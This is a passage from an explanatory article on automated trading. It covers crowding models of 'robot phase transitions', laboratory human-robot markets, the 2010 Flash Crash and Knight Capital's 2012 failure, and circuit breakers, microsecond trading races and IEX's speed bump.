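The published formulas generalise this calculation. For two strategies per agent and η below 1, the lower bound is

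σ = (N/√3) × 2^(−(m+1)/2) × √(1 − 2^(−2(m+1)))

and the upper bound is √2 times as large. The upper bound assumes that the opposite of the best strategy is always the worst, the opposite of the second-best is the second-worst, and so on. The lower bound assumes that a strategy's opposite is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, as *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Market Games* explains. For η above 1, and any number of strategies per agent, the approximate formula is

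σ = √N × √(1 − N/2^(m+1))

With m at 12 there are 8,192 strategies, most of which nobody holds. Crowds hardly form, and σ is close to the coin-tossing value.

| m | Strategies | η | σ for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.016 | 144 to 204 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.064 | 72 to 102 |
| 7 | 256 | 0.26 | 36 to 51 |
| 8 | 512 | 0.51 | 26 to 36 |
| 9 | 1,024 | 1.02 | 5 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 2.05 | 23 |
| 12 | 8,192 | 8.19 | 30 |

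Johnson and colleagues point out that σ grows in proportion to N when η is below 1, but only with √N when it is above 1. They use this to explain why jumps are so much more common at short durations. The difference depends on holding m fixed, so that agents are added without adding strategies. If the number of strategies grows in proportion to N, so that η stays the same, σ grows with √N in both regimes.

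The formulas don't show a sudden rise in σ at η = 1 either. Within the crowded regime, σ shrinks by a factor of √2 with each additional price move that agents can see. The value of 5 at m = 9 is partly an artefact, because the formula for η above 1 gives zero when there are as many strategies as agents. Some dip is real, however. In simulations, σ first falls and then rises as m grows, as Hart and Jefferies report with Johnson in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*. *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market* attributes the dip to anticrowds that are almost as large as the crowds and so cancel them.

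The model's market is therefore calmest between the two regimes. If short durations correspond to small η, prices should fluctuate least near the transition and more on the machine side. Johnson and colleagues' data show only that jumps become more common at shorter durations. This doesn't contradict the model, since a count of extreme events is a different measure from σ, but it also doesn't confirm the calm near the transition, which is the model's most distinctive feature.

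### How the model produces a crash and a rebound

A crash in the model is a run of price falls in which each fall leads the same strategies to sell again. Suppose m is 3 and rises have followed the history 000 more often than falls have. Sellers were then usually in the minority, so strategies that sell after 000 have gained points. When 000 next appears, the crowd that holds these strategies sells, and the price falls. This adds another 0, so the history remains 000 and the crowd sells again. Because the sellers are now in the majority, their strategies lose a point at every step. When the surplus of points runs out, the crowd breaks up and the fall ends.

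Johnson and colleagues call this surplus the weight on a history and compare it to a coiled spring. A weight of 15 on 000 produces about 15 falls in a row. If 111 has a large weight of the opposite kind, a crowd of buyers forms after three rises in a row, and the price rebounds. Otherwise it stays down. The model can therefore produce a crash and a recovery without news, predatory traders or an exchange rule that halts selling.

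The mechanism implies that someone who counted what had followed each history could estimate, before a crash began, how long it would last. Johnson and colleagues left testing this to future work. At their illustrative 2 milliseconds per step, Ambac's twenty falls would have lasted 40 milliseconds, but the recorded time was 25. The model also produces crashes in which, say, every fifth move is upward, and the ten-tick rule would exclude such crashes from the data.

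Adding agents who trade against the crowd should shrink the jumps, because the crowd is most predictable just before a crash. A regulator who knew nothing about the strategies in use could add agents with random ones, which in the model reduces the swings by a factor of up to √2, from 204 to 144 in the example above. A regulator with some knowledge of the popular strategies could add agents who use the opposite ones, which should make the jumps about ten times smaller. In the example, 100 more agents who always did the opposite of the best strategy would cut the largest block from 117 to 17. A regulator who knew how many agents held each combination of strategies could prevent the crash altogether by adding a few precisely chosen agents.

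This knowledge would be hard to get in a real market. Johnson and Zhao point out that trading firms keep their strategies secret, so unconnected firms may use the same one without anyone noticing. Contrary traders also need money and a willingness to risk it. Market-making programs already do some of this work, but in the French crashes they stopped when many stocks fell together, which is when it would matter most.

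### Speed enters by assumption

A step in the model could last 2 milliseconds or a day, and the model does not distinguish people from programs. Johnson and colleagues link η to speed by an argument outside the mathematics. They argue that below one second, a trading program must be simple to run quickly enough and can use little information about past prices, so m is small. Above one second, they say, people also take part, and their free will and ability to override programs make the strategies more varied, so η is large. People matter to the model only because they add variety, so the model would produce the same crowding in a market that traded once a day if only simple programs took part.

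The inference that fast programs have short memories is doubtful. With 1,000 agents, η is below 1 only if m is 8 or less. A strategy with m = 20 is a table of about a million buy-or-sell entries. The table takes up about 130 kilobytes, and a processor can look up an entry in well under a microsecond, so a program can be fast without having a short memory. Johnson and Zhao also mention that complex code is harder to debug and to explain to a firm's risk manager, but this is true of slow programs too.

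It may be misleading to think of m as memory. According to *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, the theory predicts the same volatility if random digits replace the real price history, and Cavagna's simulations found the same. The agents need to react to the same signal, but that signal needn't record past prices. This weakens the argument of Johnson and colleagues that a larger m means a longer timescale. The crash mechanism, however, does need the real history, because each fall has to lead back to 000.

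Johnson and colleagues do not estimate N, m or η for any real market, so the model doesn't explain why a transition should occur at 650 milliseconds rather than 65 or 6,500. The model also simplifies by assuming that the price always responds to a given imbalance of orders by the same amount, so it leaves out thin order books, which critics consider the main cause of the 18,520 events. The formulas for σ assume that nearly all agents trade at every step, whereas the version that reproduces realistic market prices lets agents sit out. Johnson and Zhao acknowledge that real markets don't run on a steady clock and that their results don't prove the model correct.

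### Whether richer strategies would remove the transition

Programs that take more information into account have more possible strategies, and the crowds disappear once those strategies outnumber the agents several times over. But giving each program more strategies to choose from, without more information, makes crowding worse. If each agent had four strategies instead of two, 228 of the 1,000 agents in the example would hold the best strategy, up from 121.

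Competition might push firms towards longer memory. Wakeling and Bak (2001) simulated a Minority Game with agents controlled by small neural networks. Agents with similar memory crowded together, and a single agent with a longer memory could exploit the rest. If traders face the same incentive, the simple strategies that the all-machine phase requires would be unstable, because each firm would gain by moving to a more complex one.

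Johnson and Zhao expect sophisticated programs to crowd anyway, because trading firms share employees, training, conferences and fashionable ideas. They also allow that the instabilities may last only until firms can build sophisticated strategies into fast hardware. The argument about shared ideas is plausible, and firms that train programs on the same price data may well arrive at similar strategies. But crowding would then come from imitation, which the model leaves out by assigning strategies to agents at random. Imitation could just as easily crowd investment funds that trade once a month, so although the argument strengthens the case for crowding, it weakens the case for a boundary at human reaction time.

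### Laboratory markets with people and robots

John Cartlidge and Dave Cliff, computer scientists at the University of Bristol, tested whether people and programs stop trading with one another when the programs are fast. They called this change the "robot phase transition". *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2013) describes 24 ten-minute markets they ran in March 2012 with 24 students, six at a time. Each market had six people and six programs, with three buyers and three sellers in each group. Every four seconds, some participants received permits to buy at or below a certain price or to sell at or above one. Whenever a person received a permit, a program received an identical one.

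All the programs used the same algorithm, which had outperformed other published trading algorithms in earlier research. They paused between actions for 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds, and all six programs in a market paused for the same time. If people and programs mixed freely, half of all trades would pair a person with a program.

| Programs' sleep time | Trades between two people or two programs |
|---|---|
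| 10 seconds | 47.5% |
| 5 seconds | 53.5% |
| 1 second | 54.2% |
| 0.1 seconds | 58.5% |

Only the fastest programs produced a share that clearly differed from 50%. Cartlidge and Cliff tentatively placed a boundary between 100 milliseconds and one second, but they described the effect of speed as gradual. Even with the fastest programs, 41.5% of trades still paired a person with a program. The Government Office for Science's *Computer trading* page, which introduces the original report, describes a "sudden change" to a market where every trade is between robots, which is more extreme than anything the experiment found.

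Speed alone could explain the result, without any crowding. Human and program buyers and sellers received matching permits at the same moment, so two fast programs could agree on a price while the people were still typing. Even though the six programs were identical, prices settled to within about 1% of the level that supply and demand implied, whatever the programs' speed. That isn't evidence against the crowding model, because the design couldn't produce sudden jumps. As Cartlidge and Cliff point out, each participant could only buy or only sell, within fixed price limits.

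The experiment also varied speed imperfectly, because programs woke early whenever they received a permit or a trade took place. Even a "10-second" program could respond to these events at once. Each speed had only five or six usable markets, and each group of students took part in six markets, so the results were not fully independent. Cartlidge and Cliff called for others to replicate the work.

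It is less clear whether fast programs make markets worse. *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) also reports seven markets from 2011. Traders in them captured 93.6% of the available profit when the programs slept for 0.1 seconds and 96.0% when they slept for 10 seconds, mainly because people did worse against fast programs. In the 2012 markets the figure was about 98% at every speed. Cartlidge and Cliff's 2013 paper mentions a bug in the trading algorithm that affected earlier experiments, probably including those of 2011, so the 2012 result deserves more weight.

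Other laboratory markets have produced crashes. In the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, participants could launch, stop and replace trading robots while also trading by hand. Flash crashes and sudden price surges occurred early on, and did not occur when participants could only trade by hand. Price bubbles were equally large and frequent in both settings. Since the crashes came early, they may have been caused by people's inexperience with their robots.

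In an experiment by Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), reported in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, algorithms reacted faster than people to public information about an asset's value. Their effect on traders' total gains depended on how they traded, not just on their speed. Algorithms that posted offers and waited raised total gains compared with human-only markets, but the extra gains went to the algorithms. Algorithms that accepted other traders' offers left total gains unchanged.

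### A flip that depends on the share of AI agents

Cartlidge and Cliff always used equal numbers of people and programs. *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey, 2022) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when the share of AI agents changes. The model is adapted from the Ising model, which physicists use to explain how the tiny magnets in a material line up. Each agent holds one of two opinions, +1 or −1, for example on whether a patient should have an operation. Every agent influences every other, in pairs and in groups of three, with some randomness.

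With only one kind of agent, the average opinion M satisfies

M = tanh(K × M² + J × M + h)

where K is the strength of the three-way influence, J that of the influence between pairs, and h a bias towards one opinion. The function tanh keeps M between −1 and +1. If J and h are zero and K is below about 2.016, opinion is evenly split and M is zero. As K passes that value, M jumps to about 0.95, which means that roughly 97% of agents agree. No stable state lies in between.

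Contucci and colleagues then divide the agents into people and AI, with separate strengths of influence within and between the groups. For some strengths, a tiny increase in the share of AI agents flips the collective opinion. Stronger influence among the AI agents reduces the share needed for a flip, and stronger influence among people increases it. In one case where all the three-way influences are equally strong, the share makes no difference. The flip therefore depends on how people and AI agents influence one another, which is the only difference between them in the model.

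Contucci and colleagues chose these strengths for illustration and did not measure them. They also acknowledge that they ignored time. Their equations describe the state that a group eventually reaches, whether that takes a second or a year. In this model, a change in composition can cause an abrupt collective change without any change in speed. Composition is also the direct cause in the theory of Johnson and colleagues, where shorter durations matter because people drop out and take their varied strategies with them.

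### What "phase transition" means, and where to test it

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the collective state of very many particles when a quantity such as temperature crosses a threshold. Contucci and colleagues use the term in this strict sense. Assuming an unlimited number of agents, they calculate the threshold and show that the average opinion jumps there. In a committee of ten, the change would be more gradual.

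Johnson and colleagues apply the term more loosely, both to the duration below which a power law stops fitting the price data and to the region around η = 1 in the model, where crowds give way to nearly independent agents. Johnson and Zhao fairly describe the features of the data as "reminiscent" of a physical phase transition. *Minority Games* (2008) likewise treats the crowd theory as a qualitative explanation, then gives a full solution using the methods of statistical physics. For Cartlidge and Cliff, the transition is a change in who trades with whom. They found that it happens gradually, so their evidence supports a separation between people and fast programs, but not a sharp threshold.

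Johnson and colleagues suggest that the transition in their model could occur in other systems that operate near the limits of human response. Crowding should be easier to test, because it needs only many agents who react to the same information, compete for something limited and share a few strategies. Route-planning apps could meet these conditions. If 1,000 drivers chose independently between two equally good roads, the number on either road would have a standard deviation of about 16. If ten apps each sent 100 drivers the same way, and the apps chose independently, the standard deviation would be about 158. Drivers have minutes to respond, but the swings should still shrink if the apps gave drivers different advice.

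A test of speed would have to vary how quickly the programs act while keeping the software and the proportion of people fixed. Cartlidge and Cliff suggest letting participants both buy and sell, so that jumps become possible, and varying the share of robots in a separate experiment. Real exchanges that deliberately delay orders offer a rougher version of the speed test.

Researchers could test the model of Contucci and colleagues in online discussions by raising the share of automated accounts in small steps and then lowering it again. If the change in opinion is abrupt in the model's sense, either opinion can persist over some range of shares, so the group should flip back at a lower share than the one at which it first flipped. If people respond only gradually, opinion should return along the same path. Researchers could also estimate the strengths of influence from data, since they have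 already fitted related models to data on health screening and immigration.

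## Two trading failures that lasted minutes: the 2010 Flash Crash and Knight Capital

The two best-known failures of automated trading both lasted far longer than 1.5 seconds. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down for the day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast. On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to stock exchanges over 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases people were watching and had far more time to act than any reaction-time experiment allows.

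### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American trading in futures and shares respectively. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the summary. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Fears about Greek government debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 in the afternoon, waiting offers to buy the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

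At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators' staff did not name the seller, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed. The program was set to sell 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

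| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and longer-term investors buy. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many with one another, but end up with only about 200 more. The price falls another 1.7%. |
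| 2:45:28 | Waiting offers to buy are below 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and begins to rise. |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling, while prices are rising. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The staff described a feedback loop in which high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, which raised the market's volume, and the program sold faster as volume rose. Suppose, as a rough model, that each contract the program sold led to k further trades as fast traders passed it on. Each sale then added 1 + k to the volume, and the program would sell 0.09 × (1 + k) more contracts about a minute later. The selling sustains itself only if that number exceeds one, which requires k to be more than about 10.

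The loop probably never reached full strength. High-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the total, so the whole market traded roughly 420,000. To meet its 9 per cent target, the program would have had to sell about 38,000 contracts in those minutes, but it sold only about 35,000 in the entire 13 minutes before the pause. It seems to have fallen behind just as volume surged. The loop was also slow. Because the program looked back over a full minute, there was time for only about 13 rounds before the pause.

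The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares. At about 2:45 many firms' programs stopped trading because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Staff had to decide whether to restart them, and wondered whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Some firms switched to manual trading but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume, and a significant number withdrew.

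Orders to sell at any price then reached stub quotes, which are token offers that market makers post far from the market price because they are required to keep quoting. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were priced at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening.

### What high-frequency traders did

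*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used data that identified the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010. It sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Accounts that bought and sold throughout the first three days but never held much were classed as intermediaries, and the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders.

These 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and all the intermediaries combined never held more than 6,000. In the minutes before the pause, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought, so the intermediaries could absorb at most a fifth of the excess. Most of it went to other traders, many of whom were probably selling shares at the same time.

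Kirilenko and colleagues then compared changes in each group's holdings with price changes, second by second. Slower market makers usually cushioned falls by buying as the price dropped, but this pattern changed during the crash. High-frequency traders usually bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, and they did this the same way on 6 May as on the three days before. They also often bought the last contracts available at a price just before it rose. In a falling market, the same habit means selling to the last buyers at each price, ahead of slower sellers. A version of the paper that the CFTC released in 2014 concluded that these traders did not cause the crash, but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others.

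This conclusion is reasonable, but behaviour that "did not change" can do little harm in a deep market and a lot when few buyers are left. Kirilenko and colleagues saw only completed trades, so they could not tell who cancelled the offers to buy that vanished before the pause. They do not claim that their statistical comparison shows causation. Their work also does not independently confirm the official account, which drew partly on an early version of it.

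### Spoofing and other explanations

In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and market manipulation. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone accepted them. Large fake offers to sell can make other traders expect a fall, so they lower their prices and the spoofer can buy cheaply. On the day of the crash Sarao's program displayed sell orders worth about $200 million and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before he cancelled them. CFTC investigators held him at least "significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders that day. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

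His guilty plea does not settle what caused the crash. Sarao had used such methods since 2009 without setting off a comparable crash, and according to the CFTC's complaint he switched off the program at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. His orders may have made buyers more cautious over the preceding two hours, but they can't explain why the price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds at 2:45.

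Others disputed how the large sale worked. Nanex, the market-data company that supplied the records for the 18,520 price jumps, argued that the fund's program only posted offers to sell and never accepted waiting offers to buy. But according to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found in 2016 that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available. Menkveld and Yueshen also argued that the usual trading link between the E-mini and the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 may have broken down. If so, buyers in the stock market could not have supported prices in the futures market. Easley and colleagues found abnormal patterns of buying and selling for hours before the crash, a sign that the market was already fragile.

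The best evidence that the way the fund sold mattered comes from an earlier sale. During the previous year, the same fund company had sold at least as many contracts in a single day. On that occasion it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, with no crash afterward. On 6 May it sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes. The comparison can't separate the effect of speed from that of attention to price, since the fund changed both, and the market was more nervous in May. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. That fits the evidence, although only the large sale came close to the size of the imbalance.

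### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's failure began inside the firm. The SEC's 2013 order against it, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, gives the most detailed account. Knight used an automatic router to split each customer's order into smaller orders and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

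In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme on the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code reused the software flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On 1 August orders with the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 trades a second, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

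Starting at 8:01, an hour and a half before trading opened, Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 automatic e-mails describing an error as "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. The monitoring tool also fell behind when volume was high and showed inaccurate figures.

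Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still held Power Peg, so new orders began to activate it on all eight servers instead of one.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million for the account, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions of $6.65 billion grew at a steady rate, the account passed the limit in less than a second. An automatic stop at $2 million would probably have been too sensitive for an account with other uses, but at that rate even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds.

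### Speed or understanding

Knight's response was limited mainly by how long staff took to understand the problem. They noticed it almost immediately, then spent most of an hour on the wrong explanations. If the router had run a hundred times slower, they would have been just as confused, but the first 45 minutes would have cost roughly $4.6 million.

However, the staff could have stopped the fault without understanding it, by disconnecting the router. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and that they needed clear guidance about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The router usually accounted for at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so turning it off would have failed many customers. Without a rule made in advance, someone had to choose to do that before knowing whether it was necessary.

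What limited people's ability to respond changed during the Flash Crash. The fund's program ran for about 19 minutes, so its staff had time to cancel it if they recognised that it was adding to the fall, but that was hard for one seller to see in a market that had been falling all day. For buyers, the problem was speed. Market makers wanted to pass on their contracts within seconds, as the CFTC's chairman explained in *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, and attracting traders who were willing to hold them longer took time and large price cuts. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, people hardly had time to work out whether buying was safe.

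During the stock market's 15 minutes of disorder, the main problem was again that people did not understand what was happening. Firms' programs had already stopped, so staff were not struggling to keep up with them. Buyers and sellers returned once people had checked that their data and systems were sound.

### Pauses, price bands and market-wide breakers

The pause at 2:45:28 came from a safeguard the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had before the crash. It checks for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell or buy automatically once the price reaches a set level. American regulators and exchanges added or tightened other halts afterwards.

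| Safeguard | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Futures pause, in force on 6 May 2010 | A chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about 0.6% | No trades for 5 seconds, then an auction |
| Single-stock breaker, from June 2010 | A share's price changes by 10% within five minutes | Trading in that share stops for 5 minutes |
| Price bands, from April 2013 | A share's best price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds. The band is 5% either side of the five-minute average price for most large companies, and 10% for most others | No trades outside the band. Trading stops for 5 minutes if the price stays at the edge |
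| Market-wide breaker, in its 2013 form | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes at 7% and at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% |

The bands are wider near the open and close, and for shares priced at $3 or less. The 7% and 13% breakers do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

The strongest evidence that the futures pause helped is that prices turned as soon as it ended. Five seconds is too short for a firm to assess its risks, but traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then matched them in a single auction, as it does at the start of each day. The pause therefore interrupted a race to sell and collected buyers' orders in one place. However, the selling may already have been nearly exhausted. One event can't settle this, but the exchange used such pauses 77 times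 in 2010 across all its futures, including eight in contracts linked to shares. Comparing those cases with similar falls that narrowly missed the trigger would provide much better evidence.

On 6 May, some firms also paused their own trading programs, but this had the opposite effect because it removed their orders from the market. A pause seems to help when it stops everyone at once and trading then resumes for everyone together.

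Price bands now prevent trades like those at a cent and at $100,000, because exchanges may no longer carry out trades so far from recent prices. The bands do little about smaller or faster events. The average crash among the ultrafast events of 2007 and 2008 that Braun and colleagues studied was 1.39%, well inside a 5% band. Even Ambac's 14% fall would probably have stayed within the 20% band that now applies to shares priced between 75 cents and $3. The bands would not have prevented Knight's loss either, which was about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. Prices can move that far over 45 minutes without leaving a band that moves with them.

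The bands were tested hardest on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy led to heavy selling as the market opened. The S&P 500 fell by about 5%, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. Exchanges halted trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times that day, affecting about 470 stocks and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, far more than the index itself.

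The halts probably made these gaps harder to close. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they cannot do this when trading in either is halted. Many shares had also opened late that morning, so traders could not be sure what the funds were worth. A fund that reopened too low could hit the upper edge of its band as it recovered, triggering another five-minute halt. But without the bands, some funds might have traded at even more extreme prices, as they did in 2010. Exchanges later changed how they set the bands at the open and how they reopen a halted security.

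A market-wide breaker avoids this problem by stopping all shares together. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, but the breakers of the time did not trigger. A 7% threshold would probably have halted trading from about 2:45 until 3:00, by which time most prices had recovered without a halt. It would have prevented most of the trades at absurd prices, but it would also have kept ordinary investors from trading for those 15 minutes.

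The 7% breaker first triggered in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and it halted trading on four days that month. On three of those days the S&P 500 closed below the level at which trading had stopped. These further falls do not mean the breaker failed, because the bad news was real and a pause could not change it. Trading stayed orderly after the halts, but nobody can say how it would have gone without them.

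A halt may also speed up a fall if traders rush to sell before trading stops, which economists call the magnet effect. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. On 7 January prices fell 5%, and when trading resumed the fall reached 7% within a minute or two. Chinese regulators withdrew the rule that evening, after four trading days.

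## The race for microseconds, and an exchange that added a delay

Halts and price bands interrupt trading that has already gone wrong, but they don't affect the reason trading programs became so fast. A firm can profit by acting a few millionths of a second before its rivals, even when they all have the same information.

### Why everyone buys more speed

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01. A futures contract on the whole market then jumps, and the shares are now worth £10.05. The firm's offer is out of date, or stale, and anyone who accepts it makes £40 at the firm's expense. The firm sends a message to cancel the offer while five rivals send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so only one of the six succeeds. If all six are equally fast, the firm loses £40 five times out of six, or about £33 on average. If it fills 100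 ordinary orders of the same size between such jumps, it must earn an extra 33 pence on each to cover the loss, so it offers everyone slightly worse prices.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the design of exchanges lets somebody profit from news that everyone saw at the same moment, because exchanges treat time as continuous and handle orders one by one. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping.

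The trading firms themselves would be better off if they all stopped buying speed. Suppose two firms share £10 million a year from sniping, and a faster connection costs £3 million a year. If neither buys it, each makes £5 million. If only one does, it wins every race and makes £7 million, while the other makes nothing. If both do, they split the £10 million again and make £2 million each. Whatever its rival does, each firm earns more by buying the connection, so both buy it. They then face the same choice when an even faster connection becomes available.

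Cramton and colleagues studied gaps between the price of S&P 500 futures and the price of a fund that tracks the same index. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional central bank, the median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet the gaps remained as profitable as before. Competition usually erodes easy profits, but in this case faster firms only closed the gaps sooner, and the first to trade still made the profit.

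### Counting races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data include the order that won a race but not the ones that lost, since a failed order leaves the order book unchanged. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, identified the losing orders from messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late. A British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, required the exchange to hand over the messages. The 2.2 billion messages cover about 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

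Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. The researchers set this limit by adding the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction they observed from any trader, 29 microseconds, and they capped the total at 500 microseconds.

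| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 share | 537, about one a minute |
| Gap between the first success and the first failure | 46 microseconds at the median, most often 5 to 10 |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | 22% |
| Time that races take up in an average FTSE 100 share | 0.043 seconds of an 8.5-hour day |
| Value of an average FTSE 100 race | About £2 |
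| Yearly total, all UK share trading | About £60 million |
| Yearly total, share trading worldwide | About $5 billion |

About 5,000 of these median gaps would fit into the 231 milliseconds a person needs to press a button in response to an expected flash. In about 4% of races, the losing message reached the exchange first but was processed later because of small random delays in the exchange's own computers. These clusters of messages are not coincidences, because if messages arrived at random, two would arrive within even 500 microseconds of each other only three or four times a day in an average FTSE 100 share.

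The cost estimates are less solid than the counts. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper for investors, but this assumes that competition would force firms to pass on everything they saved. The saving also depends on what counts as simultaneous, and ranges from 7% with a window of 50 microseconds to 42% with one of 3 milliseconds. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from one exchange to markets with different rules, and ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion over the same range of windows. It leaves out futures, currencies and bonds, where there may be more races because so many prices move together. The cost to an ordinary saver is tiny, at about £42 for every £1 million traded.

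### What speed is good for

Share trading became much cheaper as computers replaced people. A 2011 study by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, cited by Aquilina and colleagues, examined the New York Stock Exchange's switch to automated price updates in 2003. It found that more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, mainly for shares in large companies. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic markets clearly improved trading overall, but note that most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms were not yet competing over microseconds, so the fall is good evidence that automation cut costs but only weak evidence that the later race for speed did.

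*Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) also sets out an argument for speed from Jovanovic and Menkveld, that a fast firm can make better offers because it can withdraw a stale one before anyone takes it. The London data support this only in part. Six firms won 82% of the races. Four of them took about five times as much as they offered in races, while the other two offered more than they took. Cancellations won only about a tenth of races. The top six tried to cancel in about 35% of the races in which they had an offer at stake, against 8% for everyone else, but they still lost almost as much as slower firms on offers that rivals took in races. Fast firms may still quote better prices at other times because they can update them quickly, which a study of races would not show.

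Faster trading also corrects prices sooner. When the futures price rises, sniping pushes up the price of the related fund, and by 2011 this happened about 90 milliseconds sooner than in 2005. The firms in the race gain from this, but it is hard to see who else does. Investors who sent orders within those 90 milliseconds would get a more accurate price, but it would be a worse price for half of them.

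### 61 kilometres of fibre

The Investors Exchange (IEX), a small American trading venue that Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys* made famous, tried to make speed matter less. Incoming messages pass through a 61-kilometre coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds, and outgoing messages are delayed by the same amount, according to WatersTechnology's *IEX Hits Back at NYSE, Nasdaq*.

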